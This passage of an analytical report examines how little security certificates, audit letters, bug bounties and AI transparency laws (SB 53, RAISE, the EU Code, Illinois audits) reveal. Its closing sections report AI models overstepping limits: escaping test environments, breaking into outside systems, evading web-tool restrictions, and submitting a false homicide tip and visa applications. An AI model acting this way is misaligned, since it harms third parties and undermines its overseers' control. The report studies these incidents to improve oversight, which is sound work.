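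Edelman examined about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal, 50 were untrustworthy, or 5.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the 528,457 sites without it. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. The seal's likelihood ratio in favour of trustworthiness was about 0.45, so a careful visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

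Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and untrustworthy sites had good reason to want a certification that made them look respectable. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members also seems to have grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour.

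TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's numbers. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman's evidence is therefore weak on whether TRUSTe applied its own rules properly, but much stronger on whether visitors should have treated the seal as a general sign of honesty.

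BBBOnLine did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. At the ordinary rate, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence in its favour is modest. BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely than TRUSTe did, but it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and later stopped accepting applications, which suggests that a strict certifier may have trouble staying in business.

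An AI vendor with something to hide also has a reason to collect certificates. This incentive probably has less effect on documents that most vendors have, such as proof of compliance with a standard, than on optional extras, such as a bug bounty page.

### Six scanners and a shop full of holes

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the certifiers. Shops that take card payments online must pass regular scans under the card industry's security standard. The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside, and ordered scans from six commercial services.

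The services found between seven and 21 of the 29 flaws. The researchers repaired only what each service demanded and asked for another scan. All six services certified the shop, although by the researchers' count it still had seven flaws when the strictest service certified it and 25 when the most lenient did.

Because the researchers knew how many flaws there were, they could calculate a detection rate, which no ordinary letter contains. The rates ran from 24 to 72 per cent, so the 60 per cent in the invented example is plausible for this kind of scan. The service with the highest listed price, $2,995 a year, found 17 flaws but required repairs to only ten. For a reader of the certificate, a flaw that the service finds but allows to remain is as bad as one it misses. A $495 service used the same scanning system and gave the same results, so price was a poor guide to quality.

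The scanners did worst on the shop's own software, where the best one found two of the eight flaws and the others found none. All six missed a weakness, similar to prompt injection, that let an attacker send commands to the database through the login form.

The researchers also checked 1,203 real shops with a tool gentle enough not to disrupt them, and 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. However, the researchers assumed, but couldn't confirm, that most of these shops had passed a scan, so this is weaker evidence against the certifiers than the BuggyCart test. That test also had a small sample of six services, two of which were not on the card industry's approved list.

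The percentages may not apply to AI assessments, since an automatic scan is very different from weeks of work by experts, but the method would still be useful. A vendor could plant ten flaws in a copy of its agent, such as a tool that reveals another customer's order if the request contains a certain phrase, and see how many the testers find. If they found six, a reader would have some basis for using 60 per cent in the formula. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but outsiders usually have no detection rate at present.

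### Who pays the auditor

Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning service might make more money, because a strict one can lose customers who fail. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement, which they randomly assigned to about half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

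They changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, while other plants reported paying about 24,000. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit and 7 per cent as above it. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found 19 per cent just below and 59 per cent above. The usual price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that some auditors took none.

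False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

The results allow a rough estimate of how informative a clean reading was. Under the usual system, about 56 per cent of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors reported about 85 per cent as within it. If auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, they must have passed about 65 per cent of the violations. The likelihood ratio was then about 1.5, and a clean reading raised the chance of real compliance from 56 per cent to 66. Under the new system, on the same assumption, auditors passed only about 14 per cent of the violations, so the ratio was about 7 and a clean reading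 raised the chance from 62 per cent to 92.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they didn't randomise its timing. Their results therefore don't show that changing who pays is enough.

Gujarat's rules for auditors had not been enough to prevent false reports either. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. SOC 2 auditors are also licensed and peer reviewed, but vendors still choose and pay them. This doesn't mean that 29 per cent of SOC 2 opinions are false, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a licence removes the temptation to please the client.

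Pollution readings are also easier to check than some AI findings, because an engineer can repeat them with the same equipment and compare the numbers. For simple AI tests, a second firm could similarly rerun a random fifth of the hostile messages on the same version of an agent and compare success rates. A judgment about whether a model might escape human control would be much harder to check, given the lack of settled methods that Cotra describes.

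Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's central fund is one model, but assessors would still depend on developers for access, as METR does.

### When silence is bad news

The retailer may also have to interpret the absence of a letter. The economists Asseyer and Weksler credit Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, among others, with the "unraveling" argument, which implies that buyers should take silence as bad news. Suppose ten vendors each have a different number of serious flaws, from zero to nine, and can prove it at no cost. If all stay silent, buyers will assume each has the average, 4.5, so the vendors with four or fewer publish. The remaining vendors have seven flaws on average,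 so those with five or six publish as well. This continues until only the vendor with nine flaws is silent, and buyers can infer its number.

The argument fails if buyers don't know whether a vendor has anything to publish, because they then can't tell a vendor withholding a bad test result from one that never ran a test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information.

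In the invented example, how much a reader can infer from a vendor's silence depends on how many vendors commission a test. Suppose only 50 of the 100 do, and each publishes a letter if the testers find nothing. Then 47 vendors publish letters and 53 are silent, but only three of the silent ones are hiding a bad result. The chance that a silent vendor has a serious flaw is about 25 per cent, not much more than the original 20. If 90 vendors commission a test, it rises to about 48 per cent. If all 100 do, every silent vendor has a serious flaw.

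If a vendor won't share its results, the retailer should at least ask whether there was a test. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that companies reveal more when investors are more likely to know whether those companies have information. Customers who routinely ask for the date of the last test could have a similar effect.

Vendors may also have good reasons for silence. Dye's 1985 paper distinguishes proprietary information, whose release could change a company's future earnings, from information that would change only how investors value the company. A working attack on an agent is clearly proprietary, but the date of a test hardly is, so the retailer should worry more if a vendor withholds the date than if it withholds the attack.

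Real people often don't draw these conclusions. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players with private information published good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who relied on their disclosures were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A retailer that buys an agent once every few years gets very little such feedback.

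### How little a certifier may reveal

A certifier can also hold back information without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Sellers will still pay for the certificate, because buyers would expect low quality from a seller without one. The certifier can keep a large share of the gains even though buyers learn very little.

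*Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers with pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the product uses and the expected cost. A clean penetration-test letter is more like the Energy Star label.

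Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but dozens of audit firms in Gujarat competed by offering low prices and convenient results. Many firms offer SOC 2 examinations and penetration tests, and competition among them is more likely to help if buyers can recognise a more informative certificate and prefer vendors that have one.

Even an uninformative certificate can do some good. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier can give sellers a stronger reason to provide high quality, though a weaker one than if buyers knew everything. In the invented example, when vendors fix whatever the testers find, the retailer learns nothing from the word "clean", but six of the 20 flawed products become safe. A retailer that insists on a test and on repairs may therefore get a safer agent even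 if it learns almost nothing from the letter.

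## What laws and standards require a public summary to say

Certifiers and vendors may benefit most from revealing little, but a law can require them to reveal more. A California law on what AI developers must publish took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has a voluntary code linked to a binding law. Banks and makers of security products follow older rules that mostly don't apply to AI companies. Two useful questions for comparing these laws and standards are whether readers learn what is missing from the public version, and who vouches for that.

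None of the AI laws is likely to produce a document about the retailer's agent. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a vendor that builds its agent on someone else's model is almost certainly exempt. The law also deals only with catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A leak of customers' orders wouldn't count. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warns that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. For now, the laws help the retailer mainly through the system card of the model inside its agent.

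### California's SB 53

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model in California must publish a transparency report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A system card can serve as the report.

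Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers models they use only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

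SB 53 requires developers to report on outside evaluators but not to use any, so a developer could comply by stating that nobody outside the company took part. A developer that did involve an outside institute could truthfully write that it "contributed to our testing" whether it had run every test or supplied a few questions. For example, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 international test of AI agents for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis. Kenyan staff are co-authors of the test report, but the researchers found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

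SB 53 has stricter rules on redactions. A developer may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on how its filters work because attackers could use that information.

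The exception for secrecy is sensible, since naming the pathogen discussed in a redacted passage could defeat the purpose of the redaction. But the developer decides how much it can safely explain, and SB 53 doesn't require it to show the full text to a state official or an outside assessor. The main deterrent is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Giving a dishonest reason for a redaction might violate that ban, but the violation would go unpunished unless someone suspected it.

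### Removals that leave no mark

Information can also disappear when a developer revises a document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of SB 53, is an example. Zhu (2026) reports in *Silent Revision* that the framework has an itemised changelog for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal, so a new reader can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't compare the versions. Nothing suggests that the changelog is wrong. But the duty to explain redactions is little help here, because a developer can drop text between versions without leaving a visible redaction.

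SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong thing to require, because it explains why the framework changed but doesn't necessarily list what changed.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them. The accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30 per cent on a lenient one that counted any mention of a change's general subject. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts missed 70 per cent of the weakenings but only 52 per cent of the strengthenings. A reader who relied on the accounts would therefore have noticed roughly two weakenings for every strengthening, when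 the actual ratio was about three to one.

A Claude model did the first coding and only Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. One comparison covers Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which shows all five. On the strict standard, a reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two.

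Rewording for the public is harder to detect than either kind of removal. It is unclear whether a duty to explain redactions would cover a sentence like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but less precise than the private version. A redline would show the difference only if the company marked the changes between the private and public versions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would clarify it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes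 that a system card can again serve as the report and that developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, among other reasons. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the requirements may become more specific.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and explain the redactions on terms similar to California's. The auditor must have access to all the material it needs.

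The audit covers whether the developer complies with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, including the requirement that it follow its own framework. A company that promises little could therefore get a good result, as with a SOC 2 report, though the auditor must also recommend improvements.

An independent auditor does not guarantee an independent check of the public version. DLA Piper finds that the developer makes the redactions, sends the redacted report to the state, and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years. On that reading, no state body has an explicit right to read the full report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead describes a duty to provide a "high-level summary" within 30 days and to give the state a copy of the report on request. If that copy were unredacted,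 state officials could check the developer's reasons for the redactions. DLA Piper quotes the redaction rules directly, so its narrower reading of the state's access seems safer until regulators or courts settle the point.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

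A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk and a report on each model. It gives both to the Commission's AI Office without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It has to publish summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. A model summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and doesn't have to mark or explain what it removed.

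The EU's AI Office can read the full text, but the public may not learn that anything is missing. In California, the public should learn roughly what is missing and why, although no official automatically reads the original.

The Code is stronger than SB 53 on outside testing. It requires companies to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough, and companies that search early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code leaves fairly open how much access counts as enough, so two companies could both comply while giving their evaluators very different access.

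### Rules for banks and security products

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Supervisors select banks and other firms that must undergo threat-led penetration tests, usually at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers on live systems, with an active phase of at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and its repair plans. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so supervisors in other countries can accept the test without repeating it.

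Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and how it should resist them. A laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. In Australia, for example, the laboratories are licensed commercial firms and the certification body is a government programme (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *AISEP Policy Manual*, 2022). The certification body publishes a report, usually with the security target or a shortened version of it.

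| Document | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| DORA attestation | Test dates; critical functions in scope, and any that the testers did not test; other firms and technology suppliers involved; any use of the firm's own testers; days of active attack; documents the authority examined |
| Common Criteria certification report | Product and version; security policies; assumptions and limits of scope; architecture; testing; configuration tested; results and any comments |
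| Shortened security target, under the EU's version of the scheme | The full introduction, threats, assumptions and objectives, as far as readers need them to understand the scope; all security requirements; every security function, though the vendor may cut design details |

The DORA attestation gives the length of the attack but no findings, whereas MDSec's letter on Sophos Central gave the number of flaws but not the effort spent finding them. The attestation also identifies any critical function in scope that wasn't tested, which a vendor might prefer to leave out of its own letter. But DORA doesn't require anyone to publish the attestation, and a retailer has no right to see one.

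The rules for a shortened security target address redaction more directly. The vendor can remove or paraphrase proprietary technical information but can't omit anything a reader needs to understand the product's security properties or what the laboratory evaluated. The certification body must make sure the short version is consistent with the full one and refer to both in its report. Readers therefore know that a longer version exists and that someone other than the vendor has compared the two.

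The duty to publish assumptions would also help buyers of AI agents. Suppose a vendor sells a retailer a refund agent that was certified on the assumption that it reads text only from trusted sources. The retailer's agent reads messages from anyone, so the certificate would be nearly useless to the retailer, but the retailer could see this from the public documents. GuidePoint's letter on Copilot lists many web checks but not what the testers assumed about hostile text.

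One weakness of Common Criteria is that the vendor writes the security target and can define the product narrowly or assume that the most awkward threats won't arise. A certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration, which suits a smart card better than an AI agent whose vendor may replace the model every month.

### Assurance levels and a statement of fairness

Brundage and colleagues propose similar reporting rules for audits of frontier AI developers. An audit report would give the scope, the level of assurance, and any exclusions with the reasons for them, including a company's refusal of access. It would also contain the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. They say auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions from unjustified refusals, as financial auditors sometimes do.

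Researchers have defined four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several model versions; mostly takes the company's statements at face value | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between policy and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
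| 2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews; repeats some company tests | Problems in unsampled systems, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on computer hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

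Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-year, and were unsure whether the higher levels would be feasible in 2027. METR's ten business days of work on Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably rank at the bottom of level 1. If the summary of Anthropic's system card had included that label, readers would have been less likely to assume METR's agreement came from a deep investigation.

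The researchers' example of a level 1 conclusion is also more informative than the usual clean letter. The auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Because that sentence includes the time, the type of access and the ability tested, a buyer can guess what a longer test might find.

The company could publish a summary of the audit report with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. If the two disagreed about redactions, they could go to arbitration or, eventually, a standards body.

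An auditor's attestation that a summary is fair could prevent problems that a rule on redactions might miss. For example, an auditor who had seen the private estimate of Anthropic's research speedup could have refused to call "not yet by a factor of 2" a fair summary. But Brundage and colleagues don't define fairness in detail, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may apply a lenient standard. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to worry about who pays the auditor.

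### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own rules

Some evaluators are setting standards without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its public launch, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The first version, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions as sufficient technical access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model their own open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internal workings.

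The biosecurity group SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It applies the standard by disclosing its funding, the model configurations it could use and when it had access to them. If its access was insufficient, it explains how this probably affected its judgment of the risk. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but can't remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also removes information that would be dangerous to publish. It tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, much as METR does.

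A developer doesn't take on these duties just because its evaluator has adopted the standard. METR staff helped write AEF-1, yet METR accepted terms for GPT-5.6 Sol that let OpenAI block some of its conclusions. That seems inconsistent with an evaluator's control over its own conclusions. But METR did disclose the restriction, and Brundage and colleagues list limits on publication among the facts an AEF-1 assessment should report. A reader who knows about such a restriction can at least give the evaluation less weight.

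Readers also need a clear account of the test, not just a statement about redactions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends explaining a test's purpose and the kind of user it represents. Even an unredacted report could mislead the retailer if it didn't mention that the testers imitated polite customers.

Charnock and colleagues propose similar rules for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions were material. The developer would then publish its response to the evaluator's recommendations.

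Limited access can be a bigger problem than redaction in these assessments, because a promise not to hide unfavourable findings doesn't cover problems the evaluators had no chance to find. In July and August 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data.

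### Who vouches for what is missing

The table compares the rules and proposals on what the public learns about missing information.

| Rule or proposal | Who sees the full version | What the public learns about omissions | Who vouches for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | The developer, with no duty to show it to others | What kind of information is missing and why, as far as secrecy allows | The developer |
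| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer and its auditor; the state's rights are unclear | Much the same | The developer |
| EU Code, for companies that sign | The AI Office | Possibly nothing | Nobody |
| DORA attestation, in force | The firm; the authority gets at least a summary of findings | Nothing, since the attestation need not be public | The authority, but only to other supervisors |
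| Common Criteria, for certified products | The vendor, laboratory and certification body | That a fuller version exists and what kind of detail it may add | The certification body |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The auditor, board and executives, sometimes regulators | What the auditor's scope covered, and that the summary is fair | The auditor |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The evaluator and developer | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions | The evaluator |

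Of the schemes already in use, Common Criteria protects readers best, because it requires an outsider to compare the public version with the full one. AI developers could copy this requirement, but it would work less well for them. A smart card maker can usually hide its circuit design and still publish every security claim, whereas the secret information in an AI risk assessment may be the main reason for the conclusion. For example, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence about the speed of its research. No short version could have represented that evidence properly, so an honest assessor could only tell readers how much was missing.

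The EU could improve its current rules more easily. The AI Office already receives the full model reports, so its staff could compare them with the public summaries and announce whether the summaries are fair. Companies wouldn't have to reveal anything more to the public, but the AI Office would need enough experts to read the reports closely.

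## What the documents share, and the least a summary should contain

Under existing rules, the company being assessed decides most of what a public summary contains, and companies' choices vary widely. The table compares seven of the documents described so far, which range in openness from METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) to OpenAI's biology bounty.

| Document | What the assessor or company tested | Period | Who set the scope | How it states results | What it withholds | Deployment risks that stay invisible |
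|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's SOC 2 report | Design of security controls on its test platform | One day, August 1, 2025 | METR | An auditor's opinion and a list of controls | Nothing, but a Type 1 has no test results | Whether staff follow the rules; what AI models do |
| MDSec's letter on Sophos Central | Web application and API | November 2024 to January 2025 | Sophos, with MDSec | Number of flaws by severity | Days worked, details, repairs | Flaws in the cloud accounts behind the product |
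| Salesforce's Agentforce summary | Agentforce agents | Latest test; page updated November 2026 | Salesforce | No results | All findings | Whether hostile text can still mislead the agent |
| Anthropic's 2025 bounty | A prototype filter on a 2024 model | Two months | Anthropic | Hours, reports and successes | Little, though the hours are estimates | Everything except help with weapons |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty | Safeguards on five questions | From April 2026 | OpenAI | No results | Participants, hours, successes | Everything except help with weapons |
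| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Two models, including their use of computers and coding tools | Before release in May 2025 | Anthropic | Scores and descriptions of behaviour | Sample questions from private tests, full elicitation methods | What the model does with a vendor's tools and a buyer's data |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Agents inside four AI companies | February to March 2026 | METR, with the companies' consent | Conclusions with reasons | Private facts that the companies removed | Agents that customers use |

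Much of the missing information, such as how many days assessors worked on a test or how many people tried for a prize, would help readers weigh the result and be of little use to an attacker. Few of the companies and assessors say which changes would make their results out of date, so readers have to guess.

In six of the table's seven rows, the organisation under assessment chose or helped to choose the scope. In the seventh, METR could examine only what the companies allowed. None of the assessors in the table tested an agent with the retailer's data, refund limits and customers, so reading several of these documents instead of one does little to make up for that missing test.

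The four kinds of document differ mainly in who signs or writes them. Outsiders sign the two about ordinary security, while the developer writes the one that covers the model's behaviour at length. The fourth, a bounty page, usually has no outside signature and no results.

### Claude's actions on real websites

A recent Anthropic report allows a rough test of these documents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described four kinds of behaviour the company had not intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less serious than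 the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved killings, and Claude filled in the form as if it might know something about a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

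Three of the four documents could hardly have warned anyone that Claude might send a false tip. A SOC 2 auditor examines a company's own controls and would have no reason to ask whether the company's model might fill in a stranger's form. Penetration testers try to get into a system, but here the model was acting on other people's systems. Bounties pay people for making a model misbehave, and nobody was trying to make Claude send the tip.

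A system card could have helped a little. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs from the model). An agent may need 20 outputs to finish one task. If each had a 0.01 per cent chance of circumventing a restriction, it would happen in about one task in 500 (1 − 0.9999²⁰ = 0.002). The monitoring figure is for a different model, and no reader could have predicted a false murder tip from it, but it would still have been a good reason not to let an agent submit important forms without a human check.

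The public learned about these cases from a standalone report, which Anthropic publishes in addition to its system cards and regular risk reports. The report came late, more than four months after the visa application in May. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip and two days before the report.

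Most of this delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. Curi and colleagues report that the company discovered them in late September, so a duty to publish on the day of discovery would have saved perhaps two weeks. Detecting the incidents sooner would have shortened the delay much more. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search Anthropic made over the summer, which looked through recent test transcripts for models that had escaped from their test environments. The search wasn't aimed at cases where a model fills in a form on a page it was sent to, because that isn't an escape.

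Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a later and much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. Apart from four break-ins, it reports "no other cases of similar or worse severity." This may well be accurate, since Anthropic ranks the October cases far below the break-ins. But a reader in September could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened, although the false tip and all 20 visa applications came before then.

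Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The police and the State Department then identified themselves. Their accounts matter because a reader can judge a false tip about a murder more easily than "a sensitive form", which could mean many things.

### Eight items

No law or standard described above requires everything that readers of these documents turned out to need. The list below draws on these cases, and nobody has adopted it as a standard.

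1. The exact version and configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. A reader without those two facts might expect the public version to do the same thing a fifth of the time.

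2. What the scope excluded, and who chose the exclusions. One line on whether anyone had planted hostile text for ContractPod's AI assistant to read would have shown buyers how much GuidePoint's "Minimal" risk rating covered.

3. The dates of the work, and the changes that would end its validity. The period of the accountant's report on Agentforce ended in January, and researchers reported the web-form flaw in June. Brundage and colleagues want major releases and serious incidents to trigger a new review. A short letter can at least name the parts of the system that must stay the same.

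4. The assessor, who paid, and who could change or block the text. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid passed roughly two thirds of the violations. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers know this only because METR told them.

5. Access and effort. The summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 left out that METR had only ten business days. Effort matters for internal searches too. Anthropic first looked for break-ins with a quick AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, and missed a set that also had internet access. It found those, and a fourth break-in, only while collecting material for METR. In the search of 481 million transcripts that followed, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review.

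6. Results with denominators, before and after repairs. GuidePoint did this well for ordinary flaws by giving a count for each retest. For AI, the number of attempts is essential. Even the Mythos 5 result, which has a denominator, leaves a wide margin, because nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The summary should also define what the assessor counted, or readers may take "nothing of similar severity" to mean nothing.

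7. Serious findings still open, and incidents since the test. MDSec's letter doesn't show whether Sophos fixed the three medium-risk flaws. The false tip is the case for including incidents, since it happened long after Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 and written its system card.

8. The kind of material that somebody removed, and the assessor's view on whether it matters. METR's statement that Anthropic had taken out most of its best evidence about research speed told readers to treat the published part with caution. If Anthropic had written the statement, it would have been weaker evidence, since the company had chosen what to remove.

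A vendor could still satisfy all eight by hiring several firms and publishing only the most favorable letter, so the assessor should ask whether anyone else tested the same version and include the answer in the summary.

### A letter about a customer-service agent

Larkspur, an invented vendor, might send the retailer this letter from an invented testing firm:

> Fernhill Security conducted a penetration test of Larkspur's AI customer-service agent in September 2026, using industry-standard methods. No critical or high-risk findings remain after repairs. We consider Larkspur's security strong.

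With the eight items, a letter about the same test could look like this:

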